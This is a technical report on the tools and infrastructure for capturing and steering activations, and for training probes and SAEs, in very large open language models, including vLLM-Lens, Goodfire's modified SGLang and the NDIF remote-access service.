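These results suggest that 8-bit weights are safe for most interpretability work, and that at 4 bits researchers should refit probes, vectors and SAEs on the quantised model. But the probe, SAE and refusal-direction experiments used only dense models with at most 7 billion parameters. In an MoE model, a small rounding error can also change which experts process a token, and these experiments could not measure how often that happens. The effects may also depend on model size. *Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs* (2025) found that quantisation increased the number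 of neurons with a strong influence on the output in smaller models and reduced it in larger ones, while the number of neurons that never activate stayed about the same at 4 and 8 bits.

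## Capturing and changing activations in a running model

Goodfire could afford to collect activations from Kimi K2 Thinking because its software processed 14,000 tokens per second on each node. The usual way of recording activations is far slower, and it can save the wrong numbers, or none at all, when used inside the fast software that serves models to customers.

Researchers usually capture and change activations with hooks. In PyTorch, the library developers use to write most language models, a model consists of modules, such as an attention block or a whole layer. A hook is a function that a researcher can attach to any module, and PyTorch runs it on the module's output each time the module finishes. The hook can save the output or return an altered version for the model to continue with. For the prompt "The Eiffel Tower stands in the city of", a hook on layer 40 of DeepSeek-V3 receives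 a table with one row of 7,168 numbers per token. Adding αv, a vector v scaled by α, to the last row steers the model from that point on.

Libraries such as TransformerLens and NNsight make this more convenient. According to NNsight's package page, *nnsight*, researchers write ordinary Python that refers to internal values as if they already existed, and the library runs each line when the model reaches that point. They can overwrite a layer, compute a gradient or apply the logit lens in a few lines. Researchers often run the model with Hugging Face Transformers, a standard collection of model code. According to the developers of vLLM-Lens, a newer tool, Transformers runs at roughly a tenth of the speed of the inference engine vLLM.

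### Why hooks fail in an inference engine

Inference engines such as vLLM and SGLang get much of their speed from merging requests (continuous batching) and splitting long prompts (chunked prefill). Suppose an engine handles at most 1,000 tokens per pass and has three documents waiting, of 300, 1,200 and 500 tokens. The first pass processes the whole first document and the first 700 tokens of the second, joined end to end. The next pass processes the remaining 500 tokens of the second document and all of the third. A hook on layer 40 receives two tables of 1,000 rows, one row per token, that don't mark where each document begins or ends. To get the second document's activations, a researcher has to take rows 301 to 1,000 of the first table and rows 1 to 500 of the second.

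When two prompts start with the same instructions, an engine can also reuse the KV cache from the first prompt instead of running the shared tokens again, so a hook gets no activations for those tokens in the second prompt. With steering, cached values from a steered run can also end up in an unsteered one. vLLM's developers note that earlier code for extracting activations called the engine's internal functions directly, which meant disabling cache reuse and automatic batching, and fixing the code whenever the internals changed.

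The largest models add a further difficulty, since they don't fit on one GPU. With tensor parallelism, eight GPUs share the work of every layer. For the last matrix of a feed-forward network, this means

y = W₁x₁ + W₂x₂ + … + W₈x₈

where each GPU holds one block of the matrix and computes one term. The GPUs then add up their terms. A hook that runs before this sum gets something like W₃x₃, which has the right length and looks like a normal activation but is only one GPU's share. A hook that runs after the sum gets the full vector, but so do the hooks on the other seven GPUs, and the researcher ends up with eight identical copies.

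With pipeline parallelism, each GPU or group of GPUs holds a range of layers and passes its results to the next. A hook on layer 40 has to run on whichever machine holds that layer, and an experiment that copies an activation from layer 20 to layer 60 may involve two machines. This will be hard to avoid with Kimi K3, because Moonshot AI recommends running it on 64 or more connected accelerators.

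Expert parallelism puts different experts on different GPUs. The engine sends each token's vector to the GPUs that hold its chosen experts and then collects the results, so any one expert's inputs are a mixture of tokens from unrelated documents. The expert may also not exist as a separate module. *DeepSeek-V4* describes a single GPU program that handles both the experts' arithmetic and the communication between GPUs, so a hook can't attach to an individual expert's output. Researchers can instead save x, the input to the MoE layer, along with the router's choices. Because an expert's output depends only on x, they can load that expert later and compute Eᵢ(x) on almost any computer, since a single expert is small.

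The last obstacle is the CUDA graph. Generating one token takes thousands of small GPU operations, and launching them one by one from Python is slow, so the engine records the whole sequence once as a CUDA graph and replays it for later tokens. Python code in a hook runs during the recording but not during the replay. Yu, Xiong and colleagues (2026) explain in *Enabling Performant and Flexible Model-Internal Observability for LLM Inference* that such hooks force an engine to use slower ways of running the model. They also point out that a hook can access only the inputs and outputs of modules. The attention pattern, which gives the weight of each earlier token, usually can't be accessed because fast attention code never writes it to memory.

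### Reading a prompt and writing an answer

A model processes the prompt quickly in a phase called prefill, then generates the answer more slowly, one token at a time, in a phase called decode. Recording activations during prefill on one document produces a table with a row for every token, while each decode pass produces one row for each request in the batch.

Training an SAE requires only prefill, since researchers can feed the model's own reasoning back to it as a prompt. A token's activations depend only on that token and the ones before it, so they are mathematically the same whether the model has just written the token or is reading it back. But a steering tool has to work during decode, because a steering vector changes which token comes next and therefore all the text after it.

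The two routes give the same activations only up to rounding. GPUs add numbers in an order that can depend on how many tokens are in the batch, and a different order gives a slightly different sum. In an MoE model, even that small difference can change which experts a token uses. DeepSeek-AI wrote GPU code for V4 that gives bit-for-bit identical results whatever else is in the batch. vLLM has a similar mode, but it doesn't work with every model. According to *Language Model Security Modules* (2026), which uses activations to detect misuse, the mode works with Qwen3-4B but not with Gemma-3-4B.

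### Goodfire's modified SGLang

Goodfire described its capture system in February 2026. The company started from SGLang instead of vLLM because it judged that SGLang would need fewer changes. To simplify the job, it recorded only during prefill, so it could do without CUDA graphs, which mainly help decode. It also chose a capture point that avoids the problem of partial sums.

That point comes at the end of a layer, after the GPUs have summed their shares of the feed-forward output and added the result to the residual stream. Every GPU then holds the complete vector, so it doesn't have to be assembled from several GPUs.

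The data must then leave the GPU, but a GPU that waits for an activation to reach the computer's main memory does no other work. Goodfire's code avoids this wait by copying the activation to another part of the same GPU's memory, which is very fast, and letting the model continue. It reserves the space for these copies in advance, because requesting memory during a run also causes delays. It then adds a small record to a queue, with the copy's location, which tokens it covers, and a signal that fires once the copy is complete.

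A background CPU thread goes through this queue. For each record, it waits for the signal, then moves the activation to pinned main memory, which the operating system will not relocate, so the GPU can transfer data there directly and quickly. Another thread compresses the activations and writes them to disk. The model, the transfer and the disk can therefore run at different speeds, as long as none of the buffers fills up.

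The writing thread also matches each row to its document. In the example with three documents, it would cut the first table after row 300, label the remaining 700 rows as tokens 1 to 700 of the second document, and label the first 500 rows of the next table as tokens 701 to 1,200. It combines SGLang's record of where each text starts in the batch with a count of how much of that text came in earlier chunks. Goodfire warns that some of SGLang's fields, including the one for sequence lengths, mean different things in prefill and decode. A mistake here would be hard to notice because the activations would look normal, but an SAE feature might appear to respond to text from another document.

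Goodfire estimates that a more naive approach on the same ten nodes would have taken about a week instead of six hours. The data volume was manageable because the system recorded only one layer. At 14,000 tokens per second, one layer of Kimi K2 produces 0.2 GB per second before compression. All 61 layers would produce 12 GB per second, more than many single drives can write.

Goodfire later added steering to the same system and used it to change Kimi K2 Thinking's reasoning as the model generated it. The company has not described how the steering works.

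### vLLM-Lens

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI systems, has released vLLM-Lens, a free tool for both reading and steering a model's activations. It is a plugin, so researchers can install it alongside an ordinary copy of vLLM instead of maintaining a modified engine. Its package page, *vLLM-lens*, lists Alan Cooney as the developer.

Researchers ask for activations in the same call that sends the prompt. They can list the layers to record or supply a steering vector. With a steering vector, they specify its strength and the layers and token positions where it applies, and they can choose to match its length to the activation's. The plugin intercepts the call, sets up PyTorch hooks if they aren't already there, and sends any steering vectors to the processes that control the GPUs.

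To find the right rows, vLLM-Lens uses two lists that vLLM keeps for every pass. One gives the row where each request starts, and the other identifies each request. For the first pass in the earlier example, the boundaries would be 0, 300 and 1,000. If only the second request specified steering, the hook would add the vector to the 700 rows between the last two boundaries and leave the first 300 unchanged. One batch can therefore include a steered prompt, a prompt with a probe and a prompt with neither. This makes it practical to question a model and examine its activations in the same experiment. Previously, researchers often generated text in vLLM and then loaded the model again in Transformers.

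When several GPUs share a layer, they sum their results and then all hold the same residual stream. vLLM-Lens therefore records activations from only one GPU, but it adds steering vectors on all of them, because each GPU computes its share of the next layer's attention heads and neurons from its own copy of the residual stream. If only one of eight GPUs added the vector, seven-eighths of the next layer would run on the unsteered version.

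vLLM-Lens compresses the recorded activations without loss, keeps them in main memory and attaches them to the response. Before doing so it cuts off any surplus rows, since vLLM sometimes computes a few tokens past the end of an answer.

The developers compared the speed of vLLM-Lens with that of other tools. Each tool ran OPT-30B, an older dense model from Meta, on a single GPU. It generated answers to 1,000 prompts from Alpaca, a set of simple instructions, and recorded the residual stream at one layer for every token. vLLM-Lens was 8.1 times as fast as Transformers with hooks, 10.6 times as fast as NNsight's vLLM version, and 44.8 times as fast as TransformerLens. It was about 20% slower than vLLM with no recording.

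The comparison was reasonably fair to the slower tools. vLLM sets its batch size automatically, so for the Transformers-based tools the developers started at 512 prompts and halved the number until the run fitted in memory. Most of the speed gap seems to come from vLLM itself. If recording adds 20% overhead, plain vLLM must have been about ten times as fast as Transformers on this task, and vLLM-Lens keeps most of that advantage. Little can be inferred from this result about MoE models or work spread over many GPUs.

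The developers tested those separately and didn't compare them with a competitor. They ran three lie-detection probes on 371 role-playing conversations, using nodes with four H100s each. The last column below is the time multiplied by the number of GPUs.

| Model | Total parameters | Nodes | GPUs | Time (min:s) | GPU-minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 27B | 1 | 2 | 1:58 | 4 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 117B | 1 | 4 | 1:56 | 8 |
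| DeepSeek V3.2 | 671B | 4 | 16 | 3:22 | 54 |
| GLM-5 (8-bit) | 744B | 5 | 20 | 5:43 | 114 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 1T | 4 | 16 | 4:26 | 71 |

At $2.74 per GPU-hour, the evaluation would cost about $3.20 on Kimi K2.5 and $5.20 on GLM-5. Kimi K2.5, which has a trillion parameters, took 18 times as much GPU time as Gemma 3 and has 37 times as many parameters. The times don't give a clean ranking of the models because the runs used different numbers of GPUs and pipeline stages. But they show that a probe study on a model of this size can take minutes once the hardware is available, which matters to researchers who need to run it many times.

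The developers acknowledge that all these tests ran on Isambard, the British computing cluster for which they had optimised vLLM-Lens, so the results may favour their tool. They had hoped to include NNsight's vLLM version in the multi-node test, but it ran out of memory even with small models.

The benchmark used NNsight 0.6.3, and NNsight has since caught up to some extent. In a provisional test, the vLLM-Lens developers found that a later development version of NNsight matched their tool on one GPU and was 1.9 times slower on four. By 23 November 2026 NNsight had reached version 0.8.4, which comes with a vLLM wrapper, so the factor of 10.6 applies to an outdated version. The current vLLM-Lens package page, for version 1.1.0, still recommends NNsight or TransformerLens to researchers who need more flexibility.

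vLLM-Lens itself works only with the residual stream. Researchers who want attention outputs or router scores have to add hooks to its source code, a job the developers consider easy enough for coding agents. Activation patching is possible without any changes. To replace h with h_patch at some position, a researcher can record both vectors and then steer with the difference, h_patch − h, at full strength.

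Inference engines only run models forwards, so they can't compute the gradients that attribution patching needs. Using this method on a model like Kimi K2 still requires slower software that can also run backward passes.

### Recording inside the graph

Other tools keep CUDA graphs. Yu and colleagues' DMI-Lib replaces the Python hook with a GPU instruction that copies an activation to a buffer. Since this is an ordinary GPU operation, the engine can record it in the graph and replay it. Adding a capture point takes two lines in the model's code, and the point can be in the middle of a module. A background process empties the buffer, much as in Goodfire's system. If the data arrives faster than the connection to main memory can carry it, the user can slow the model down or drop some requests. DMI-Lib slowed offline batches by 0.4% to 6.8%, compared with about 20% for vLLM-Lens, though the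 two teams used different models and tasks.

Yu and colleagues also tested whether recording activations changes the output of a small model, Qwen3-0.6B. Recording the residual stream left the output identical to the last bit, but recording attention's queries and keys at 16-bit precision changed it slightly. The compiler normally merges neighbouring operations and keeps the intermediate values at higher precision, whereas a capture point forces it to round those values and write them out. A run with such capture points therefore doesn't exactly match the run a user would get.

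Tools that handle graphs well do not necessarily handle very large models. The capture tool in *Language Model Security Modules* works with graphs, chunked prompts and prefix reuse in vLLM 0.19, but not with tensor, pipeline or data parallelism, and its developers have checked its residual-stream capture only on Gemma 3. *Distributed Interpretability and Control for Large Language Models* (2026) supports tensor parallelism and records attention, feed-forward and layer outputs in a single pass, but it is designed to record only one token of one text at a time. IBM's plugin for vLLM, described in *vLLM Hook v0* (Ko and Chen, 2026), is aimed more at defence and control, with uses such as detecting adversarial prompts from attention patterns and activation steering.

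vLLM now has a built-in method as well. As vLLM's documentation shows, a user lists the layers and the engine saves their activations to a file. The feature grew out of speculative decoding, a technique in which a small model drafts tokens for a large one to check, since developers need a large model's activations to train the small one. It is a convenient source of data for probes and SAEs, but it does not steer. One detail is easy to miss. The saved output of the last layer has not gone through the model's final rescaling step, so anyone who wants next-token predictions from it has to apply that step first.

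### Models without a single residual stream

All the models in the vLLM-Lens benchmarks have an ordinary residual stream. DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K3 don't, so a tool that records "the output of layer 40" may give misleading results on both.

In DeepSeek V4's update rule, X′ = B X + C F(A X), X consists of four vectors, which contain 28,672 numbers in total in V4 Pro. The layer F takes the blend A X as its input, which contains 7,168. Researchers who record only the blend capture the layer's input and keep the data at its usual size, but they lose most of X. They also can't reconstruct one layer's input from another's, because each layer computes a different blend from all four vectors. If they record X instead, they can compute the blend later, because DeepSeek-AI's formulas derive A, B and C from X and fixed weights.

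To steer such a model, a researcher can add v to the blend or to all four vectors. Adding v to the blend directly changes only one layer's computation and affects later layers only through that layer's output. Adding v to all four vectors has an effect that persists from layer to layer, as it would in an ordinary residual stream, because each row of B sums to one and mixing therefore leaves the four copies of v unchanged. Each layer then receives v multiplied by the sum of the four entries of A. DeepSeek-AI keeps every entry between 0 and 1, so this factor lies between 0 and 4 and varies with the layer and the token. Adding v also changes X, and therefore A, B and C. A steering strength that works well at one layer may therefore be wrong at the next.

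Recording only one of the four vectors would be risky. In *Ablate and Rescue*, Peng, Rai and colleagues (2026) trained a 781-million-parameter model with the same kind of residual stream to study how it uses its four vectors, which they number 0 to 3. They set two vectors to zero at some layer, measured how much the model's predictions changed, then restored one and measured how much of the change went away. When they removed vectors 0 and 1, restoring vector 0 undid 84% of the change on average, and restoring vector 1 undid 59%. Vectors 0 and 2 were closer to interchangeable, with restoration undoing 81% and 75% of the change respectively. Some vectors with similar contents differed a lot in how much the predictions depended on them.

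This model passed a basic knowledge check on only 65 of 21,919 factual prompts, so Peng and colleagues had to measure overall changes in its predictions instead of whether it still gave the right answers. Vector 0 in V4 Pro may not play the same role, or any fixed role, but the experiment is a good reason to record all four vectors until someone has repeated it on V4. Recording them in a fast engine takes some care. vLLM 0.22.0 runs V4 with CUDA graphs and merges the vector-mixing steps into larger GPU operations, which leaves fewer places to attach a hook.

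Kimi K3 uses a method that Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Residuals*, introduced to deal with a side effect of plain addition. As layers keep adding to the residual stream, it grows, and each layer's contribution becomes a smaller part of the total. In their method each layer takes a weighted average of earlier results. In the notation of *Depth Memory* (2026), slightly simplified, the input to layer l is

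a = Σ wᵢvᵢ, with wᵢ = exp(q · norm(vᵢ)) / Σⱼ exp(q · norm(vⱼ))

where q is a vector that layer l learned in training and norm rescales each vᵢ to a standard size. The weights add up to one, and they differ between tokens because the vᵢ do.

Keeping every layer's output would take too much memory, so Moonshot AI divided K3's 93 layers into seven blocks of 12 and a last block of 9. The vᵢ are the token's starting vector, the summed output of each finished block, and the running sum of the current block. For layer 40, which is in the fourth block, these are the starting vector, three block sums, and the sum of the outputs of layers 37 to 39.

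A hook that records the running sum would therefore capture a vector that restarts from zero at layers 13, 25, 37 and so on. After layer 37, the sum contains that layer's output and nothing from the previous 36 layers. A probe trained on these vectors might do well at layer 36 and badly at layer 37, which would look as if the model had discarded information that is in fact in another vector. The weighted average a is a better default because it is what the layer works on, and it is no larger than an ordinary activation. Recording everything takes up to nine vectors per token. If a tool splits K3 across machines by layer, the engine already passes the finished block sums to later machines, so the tool can collect all nine vectors in one place.

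A steering vector added to K3's running sum at layer 30 becomes part of the third block's sum, and layer 60 receives it multiplied by the weight that layer 60 gives to that block. If all the weights were equal, this would amount to an ordinary residual stream, because layers rescale their input. The more weight a layer gives the third block relative to the others, the more the vector affects that layer. A large enough vector will also change the weights. Recording the weights during a steered run would show whether a vector that had no effect pointed in the wrong direction or never reached the later layers.

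Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* explains that the 24 full-attention layers in K3.1 Pro now use a learned selector, which picks up to 2,048 earlier tokens for each new one. To find which earlier text could have affected a token through these layers, a tool has to record which tokens the selector picked as well as the attention weights.

Both kinds of residual stream are spreading to smaller models, which should make it cheaper to develop methods for them. Raschka lists GLM-5.3-Flash as another model with four vectors per token. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes a model that averages over blocks, as K3 does, but with only four layers in each block. The model's 80 billion parameters take up 160 GB at 16 bits and fit on three H100s.

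## Shared remote access through NDIF and similar services

To use the tools described so far, a researcher needs a machine big enough for the model. Most university groups don't have eight H200s, but they can send an experiment to someone else's machine, where the model is already in memory. The main public service of this kind is the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) in the United States, which is free and runs experiments written with NNsight.

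*NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024), which introduced both systems, surveyed the models studied in 184 interpretability papers. Of the papers published since February 2023, 60.6% studied models that scored below 40% on MMLU, a four-choice exam on which guessing scores 25%, even though much better open models were available by then. The paper attributes part of the gap to the hardware and engineering that large models require.

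### Who runs NDIF and which models it offers

David Bau, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, directs the team that develops NDIF. The US National Science Foundation funds it with a $9 million award, according to NCSA's *DeltaAI Utilized in Groundbreaking Research Project to Democratize AI*. NCSA is the supercomputing centre at the University of Illinois that provides the machines. As of June 2026, NDIF's *Cracking open AI's black box* listed one node with eight H200s and six nodes with four A40s each. The A40 is an older GPU with 48 GB of memory. The A40s have slightly more memory in total than the H200 node (1,152 GB against 1,128 GB), but it is spread over six machines.

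The same page listed four models. Llama 3.1 8B and 70B were "hot", while Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek R1 were "warm", which presumably means NDIF has to load them into GPU memory before use. The H200 node can't hold both warm models at once, since Llama 3.1 405B takes 810 GB at 16 bits and DeepSeek R1 takes 671 GB even at 8 bits.

DeepSeek R1 is a reasoning model built on DeepSeek-V3, with the same architecture. NDIF therefore covers two entries in the first section's table of models, one directly and DeepSeek-V3 indirectly, through R1. In April 2026 NDIF's *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI* also advertised gpt-oss-20b, the smaller counterpart of gpt-oss-120b. Neither list includes a trillion-parameter MoE model, or any other model in the table released after DeepSeek-V3. Researchers who want to study Kimi K2, DeepSeek V4 Pro or Kimi K3 still have to find their own hardware.

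This falls short of the original plan. The example experiment in *Creating a Resilient AI Ecosystem with NDIF and NNsight* (Bau, 2024) runs on an imaginary trillion-parameter model called "huge-model-1T". Kimi K2 Thinking, a real model of that size, would fit in the H200 node's memory if the other large models were unloaded. In autumn 2025, NDIF recruited users for a pilot that let them load models themselves, and it aimed to eventually support any model on Hugging Face (NDIF, 2025). It has since advertised on-demand deployment, including of training checkpoints. A researcher could therefore request Kimi K2 Thinking, but it would use most of the best node, leaving little of it for everyone else.

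According to NDIF's *The Fabric*, the service is for researchers and educators with a US affiliation or a US collaborator, but the software has no such restriction.

### One request from laptop to server

Suppose a researcher has a steering vector v that should push Llama-3.1-405B from Paris towards Rome. They want to record the residual stream at layer 40, add the vector there and see the new prediction. In the current version of NNsight, the code is roughly:

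```
model = TransformersModel("meta-llama/Meta-Llama-3.1-405B")

with model.trace("The Eiffel Tower stands in the city of", remote=True):
    out = model.model.layers[40].output
    h = out[:, -1].clone().save()
    out[:, -1] += 4 * v.to(h)
    token = model.output.logits[0, -1].argmax(-1).save()

print(model.tokenizer.decode(token))
```

The index −1 selects the last token, "of". The code clones the activation because the next line changes it in place, and without a copy the researcher would get back the steered version. The last line of the block picks the highest-scoring next token.

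In the first line, NNsight downloads only a description of the model's structure from Hugging Face, not the 810 GB of weights. This description lets code on the laptop refer to layer 40. For models with restricted licences, Hugging Face provides the description only to approved users, so NDIF doesn't need its own approval system.

In the design that Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues published, nothing inside the block runs at first. NNsight converts it to an intervention graph, a list of operations and the values that pass between them. The model itself is also a graph, with values V and operations A. The researcher's code is a small second graph, with values V′ and operations A′, and two kinds of connection join it to the model:

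getters ⊆ V × A′

setters ⊆ V′ × A

A getter passes a value from the model to one of the researcher's operations, and a setter passes a result back into the model. In the example, one getter passes the output of layer 40 to a copy operation and another passes it to the addition. A setter passes the sum to layer 41 in place of the original output. A third getter passes the final scores to the operation that picks the best token. The combined graph must not contain a loop, so a researcher can't read layer 60 and use the result to change layer 40 in the same run.

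NNsight saves this graph as JSON and sends it to NDIF, where it joins the queue for Llama-3.1-405B. Tensor parallelism splits the model across several GPUs. The first GPU process receives the graph and passes it to the others, so each has the whole experiment but only a slice of the weights. Together they run the model with the researcher's operations inserted at the right points. The first process then collects only the values marked with .save() and puts them in a store, and the laptop downloads them as soon as it is notified that they are ready.

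The next request in the queue may come from a different user with a different experiment. It runs on the same copy of the weights, which is unchanged because the addition at layer 40 was part of the first user's graph, not the model. Requests that take a fraction of a second can therefore share one model, whereas an ordinary computing cluster would give each researcher a whole machine for hours and leave them to load the model themselves.

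NNsight has since replaced the graph. According to its developers' guide, the library now extracts the code inside the block and runs it in a separate thread alongside the model. When the code requests the output of layer 40, the thread waits until the model reaches that layer, then receives the actual numbers and continues. In January 2026, Fiotto-Kaufman (2026) changed the format of remote requests to compressed source code, so that a laptop and a server with different versions of Python can work together. The researcher's code in the example hardly changes, and it must still request layers in the order the model runs them. Code that requests layer 5 and then layer 2 gets stuck, because layer 2 has already run.

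### Safety and its costs

The graph was designed to let strangers share a model. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues contrast it with Garçon, an internal Anthropic system in which researchers attach arbitrary code to a model on a remote cluster. Arbitrary code can read files, change the weights or spy on another user's experiment, so each Garçon user needs their own copy of the model. Ten users of Llama-3.1-405B would need 8.1 TB of GPU memory, instead of 810 GB for one shared copy. A graph can contain only operations that the server supports, mainly PyTorch's 217 basic tensor operations, and the server can inspect all of them before it runs any. Users who need to change the model's parameters must work on a copy of them.

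Using source code removes some of this protection, because Python can do far more than tensor arithmetic. The safety of the shared server now depends more on how well NDIF isolates each user's code. But the tool is much easier to use, since the graph made some ordinary programming awkward. For example, an instruction such as "if this activation is above 10, set it to zero" was a problem because the activation had no value yet when the graph was being built. In the current version, the instruction works like any other Python.

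Debugging is still harder than on a local machine. Because the code runs on a remote server, an ordinary error message would point to a line deep inside NNsight. The library rewrites the message to show the researcher's own line, and it sends printed output back from the server. Researchers can also catch mistakes such as a vector of the wrong length by doing a trial run with fake tensors, which have a shape but no contents. A trial run does not catch every mistake. For example, if the code appends results to a list created outside the block that is sent to the server, the remote run finishes without an error but the list on the researcher's laptop stays empty.

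Custom operations cause problems when they depend on code that the server doesn't have. Since January 2026, researchers have been able to send their own modules with a request, and a new function compares local package versions with those on the server. A new version of Transformers can change what a layer returns, so this check is worth doing before attributing a strange result to the model.

Long jobs are least suited to a shared service, because everyone else in the queue has to wait. Researchers can submit a job and check on it later, or bundle many runs into one session. A session waits in the queue only once, and later runs can use activations from earlier ones without sending them to the researcher's computer, which suits activation patching. But a full patching sweep would put a heavy load on a shared server, so attribution patching or a coarse sweep is more reasonable.

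### Why small results matter

The example returns one token and one vector of 16,384 numbers, which takes up 33 KB at 16 bits per number. Saving the residual stream at all 126 layers for all of the prompt's ten or so tokens would return about 41 MB, over a thousand times as much. The difference hardly matters for a single prompt, but it can make remote access impractical for larger studies. The table assumes a connection of 60 MB per second, the speed in one of the tests by Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues.

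| What the researcher downloads from Llama-3.1-405B | Size | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 prompts, last token, one layer | 0.33 GB | 5 seconds |
| 10,000 prompts, last token, all layers | 41 GB | 11 minutes |
| 10,000 prompts of ten tokens, all tokens and layers | 413 GB | 1.9 hours |
| 3 billion tokens, one layer, for an SAE | 98 TB | 19 days |

Researchers can often avoid downloading activations by doing more of the work on the server. NNsight allows training loops inside a request, so a researcher could train a probe on the server and download only its weights, which are 33 KB for one layer. Training an SAE this way would take too much GPU time on a service like NDIF.

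Bau's memo gives a second reason to keep results small. Companies with closed models worry that outside access to internals would let someone copy the weights. If legitimate experiments need only small downloads, the host can limit outgoing bandwidth so strictly that copying a huge model would take all users' combined allowance for months or years and be easy to notice. The European service described below handled about 700 requests on its busiest day. If each had returned one 33 KB vector, the total would have been 23 MB that day, and downloading the 810 GB of Llama-3.1-405B at that rate would take 97 years. The memo presents limiting bandwidth this way as a middle way between closed and open models. NDIF has so far applied the approach to open models, where copying isn't a concern.

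### The speed tests of 2024 and 2025

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues tested NNsight and NDIF for a paper they first published in July 2024 and revised for the ICLR conference in 2025. The tests predate the switch to source code and the current hardware. Each test timed activation patching on 32 sentences from a standard dataset, in which the model has to work out, for example, that John gave the drink to Mary. They repeated each measurement 128 times.

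The first test compared NNsight with baukit, pyvene and TransformerLens on a local machine with four H100s. On Llama 3.1 8B, patching took 0.335 seconds with NNsight and between 0.332 and 0.352 seconds with the others. Results on Gemma 7B were similar. Loading the model took 4.5 to 6 seconds with most of the libraries and 21 seconds with TransformerLens, which converts the weights to its own format. Without an inference engine, then, the choice of library makes little difference to patching speed on models of this size.

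The second test compared a local machine with NDIF for Meta's OPT models, which range from 125 million to 66 billion parameters. Local loading time grew almost in proportion to model size, while NDIF already had the models loaded and added only a roughly constant delay for sending the request and the results. In this set-up, remote execution was faster for models with at least 3 billion parameters. The advantage is largest for someone who runs a few quick experiments at a time, because a researcher with their own machine can load the model once and use it for many experiments.

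The third test compared NDIF with Petals, a system in which volunteers each host some of a model's layers. Both ran on a single RTX A6000 over the 60 MB per second network. They were about equally fast at ordinary text processing, but NDIF was much faster at patching because it edits activations on the server, while Petals has to send them to the researcher's computer for editing and then back.

None of these tests used an MoE model or anything larger than 66 billion parameters, and they didn't measure how long people wait when many use the service at once. For Llama-3.1-405B on a busy day, the queue and the time to load a "warm" model may affect the wait more than anything the paper measured. NDIF first offered that model through a pilot programme that took applications until the end of 2024.

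### The European pilot

NDIF publishes its server software, so other institutions can run their own version. The University of Applied Sciences in Ansbach, Germany, ran one, called the European Deep Inference Fabric, from 12 May to 25 June 2025. In *eDIF*, Heithoff, Kalogiannis and colleagues (2025) describe the project as a feasibility study, for which they chose 16 researchers in seven countries from 29 applicants.

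Their server had eight RTX A6000 GPUs with 48 GB each, or 384 GB in total, which is too little for even a 4-bit copy of Kimi K2. The three main models it hosted were GPT-2 small, an 8-billion-parameter model and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B. The last is a dense Llama model that DeepSeek trained to imitate DeepSeek R1's answers, and it has little in common with R1 internally.

The three models used all eight GPUs, although at 16 bits their weights would take up only about 158 GB. The software reserved whole GPUs for each model, so the other models could not use the leftover memory. Models spread over several GPUs sometimes crashed. Usage rose from a few requests a day to more than 700 near the end. The server processed most requests but occasionally froze, and some users waited up to 30 minutes to download activations.

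Participants rated the service 4.2 out of 5 for ease of use and getting started. About half estimated that it saved them 10% to 30% of their time, a third estimated 30% to 50%, and one person estimated more than 50%. Heithoff and colleagues acknowledge that few people gave feedback, and these shares would fit just six respondents. Researchers mostly used the server to patch activations and apply the logit lens to GPT-2, which many laptops can run, and the 8-billion-parameter model. They used the 70-billion-parameter model only occasionally. Some of this was probably people learning the system, but it suggests that access to a larger model isn't enough to move research onto it.

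The project came closest to hosting a frontier-class model in a separate test at the university in Erlangen and Nuremberg, which ran Llama 4 Maverick, a 400-billion-parameter MoE model. The machine had eight AMD GPUs with 1,536 GB of memory in total, enough for Kimi K2 at 8 bits. Moving the software from Nvidia to AMD took only small changes. The cluster's rules were the bigger obstacle. It allocated machines for limited periods, but a shared model has to stay loaded. It also did not allow Docker, the packaging system that NDIF's software relies on. Many universities run their clusters similarly, so having enough GPUs isn't sufficient to host a service like this. Ansbach planned to keep its server open to selected pilot users and was negotiating for access to H200s at Heilbronn University.

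### When a host withdraws

Companies have also offered hosted interpretability, at a higher level of abstraction than NDIF. In December 2024 Goodfire launched Ember, an interface that let customers use a model together with an SAE Goodfire had already trained. Goodfire's *Mapping the Latent Space of Llama 3.3 70B* describes the largest version. Users could browse a map of features, look up which ones were active in a text, and turn them up or down, without training anything or writing PyTorch.

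This convenience meant that Goodfire chose the model and layer users could examine, and it removed features it considered harmful, such as graphic descriptions of crime. About 3.5% of the 70-billion-parameter model's features were missing, as were 30% of a smaller model's, though these figures include "dead" features that never activate. Safety researchers could apply for the full set of features.

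In February 2026 Goodfire announced that it had deprecated both the demo and the interface. Researchers whose experiments called Ember can still compute the same feature strengths with a few H100s, because Goodfire's *Announcing Open-Source SAEs for Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B* had released the SAEs' weights the year before, and Meta's model was also open.

The labels were less secure because the download page, Goodfire's *Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct-SAE-l50*, directed readers to Ember for them. A label such as "speaks like a pirate" makes feature number 20,000 usable. Neuronpedia, a public site for browsing SAE features, had added the same SAE in autumn 2025 and has pages showing what each feature responds to. But in January 2026, visitors to Neuronpedia's *Llama 3.3 70B Instruct SAE* page couldn't yet search for features by running their own text through the model.

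Hosts that only return text drop models as well. The data company Databricks set 15 February 2026 as the retirement date for Llama 3.1 405B and recommended gpt-oss-120b instead (*Generative AI models maintenance policy*). Jetstream2 (2025), a US research cloud, replaced Llama 3.3 with Llama 4 Scout within three months of opening its service. The newer model may give customers better answers, but it is a different object of study for interpretability researchers. A steering vector for Llama-3.1-405B can't be added to the much narrower residual stream of gpt-oss-120b, and researchers would have to train a new probe or SAE from scratch.

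If a remote service is withdrawn, researchers studying open-weight models may lose time and money, but they can continue their research elsewhere if they have kept the exact version of the weights, the SAE and its labels, the steering vectors, and the same software versions. NNsight makes part of this move easy, since the same code runs on a large enough local machine once the researcher removes `remote=True`.

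## Sparse autoencoders on models from 70 billion to a trillion parameters

Few organisations have trained an SAE on a model with 70 billion or more parameters. Most of the public evidence comes from Goodfire's work on Llama 3.3 70B, DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K2 Thinking, with less evidence for the larger models.

### How an SAE learns its features

An SAE's encoder computes the feature strengths f from an activation h, and its decoder computes the approximation ĥ from f:

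f = ReLU(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec f + b_dec

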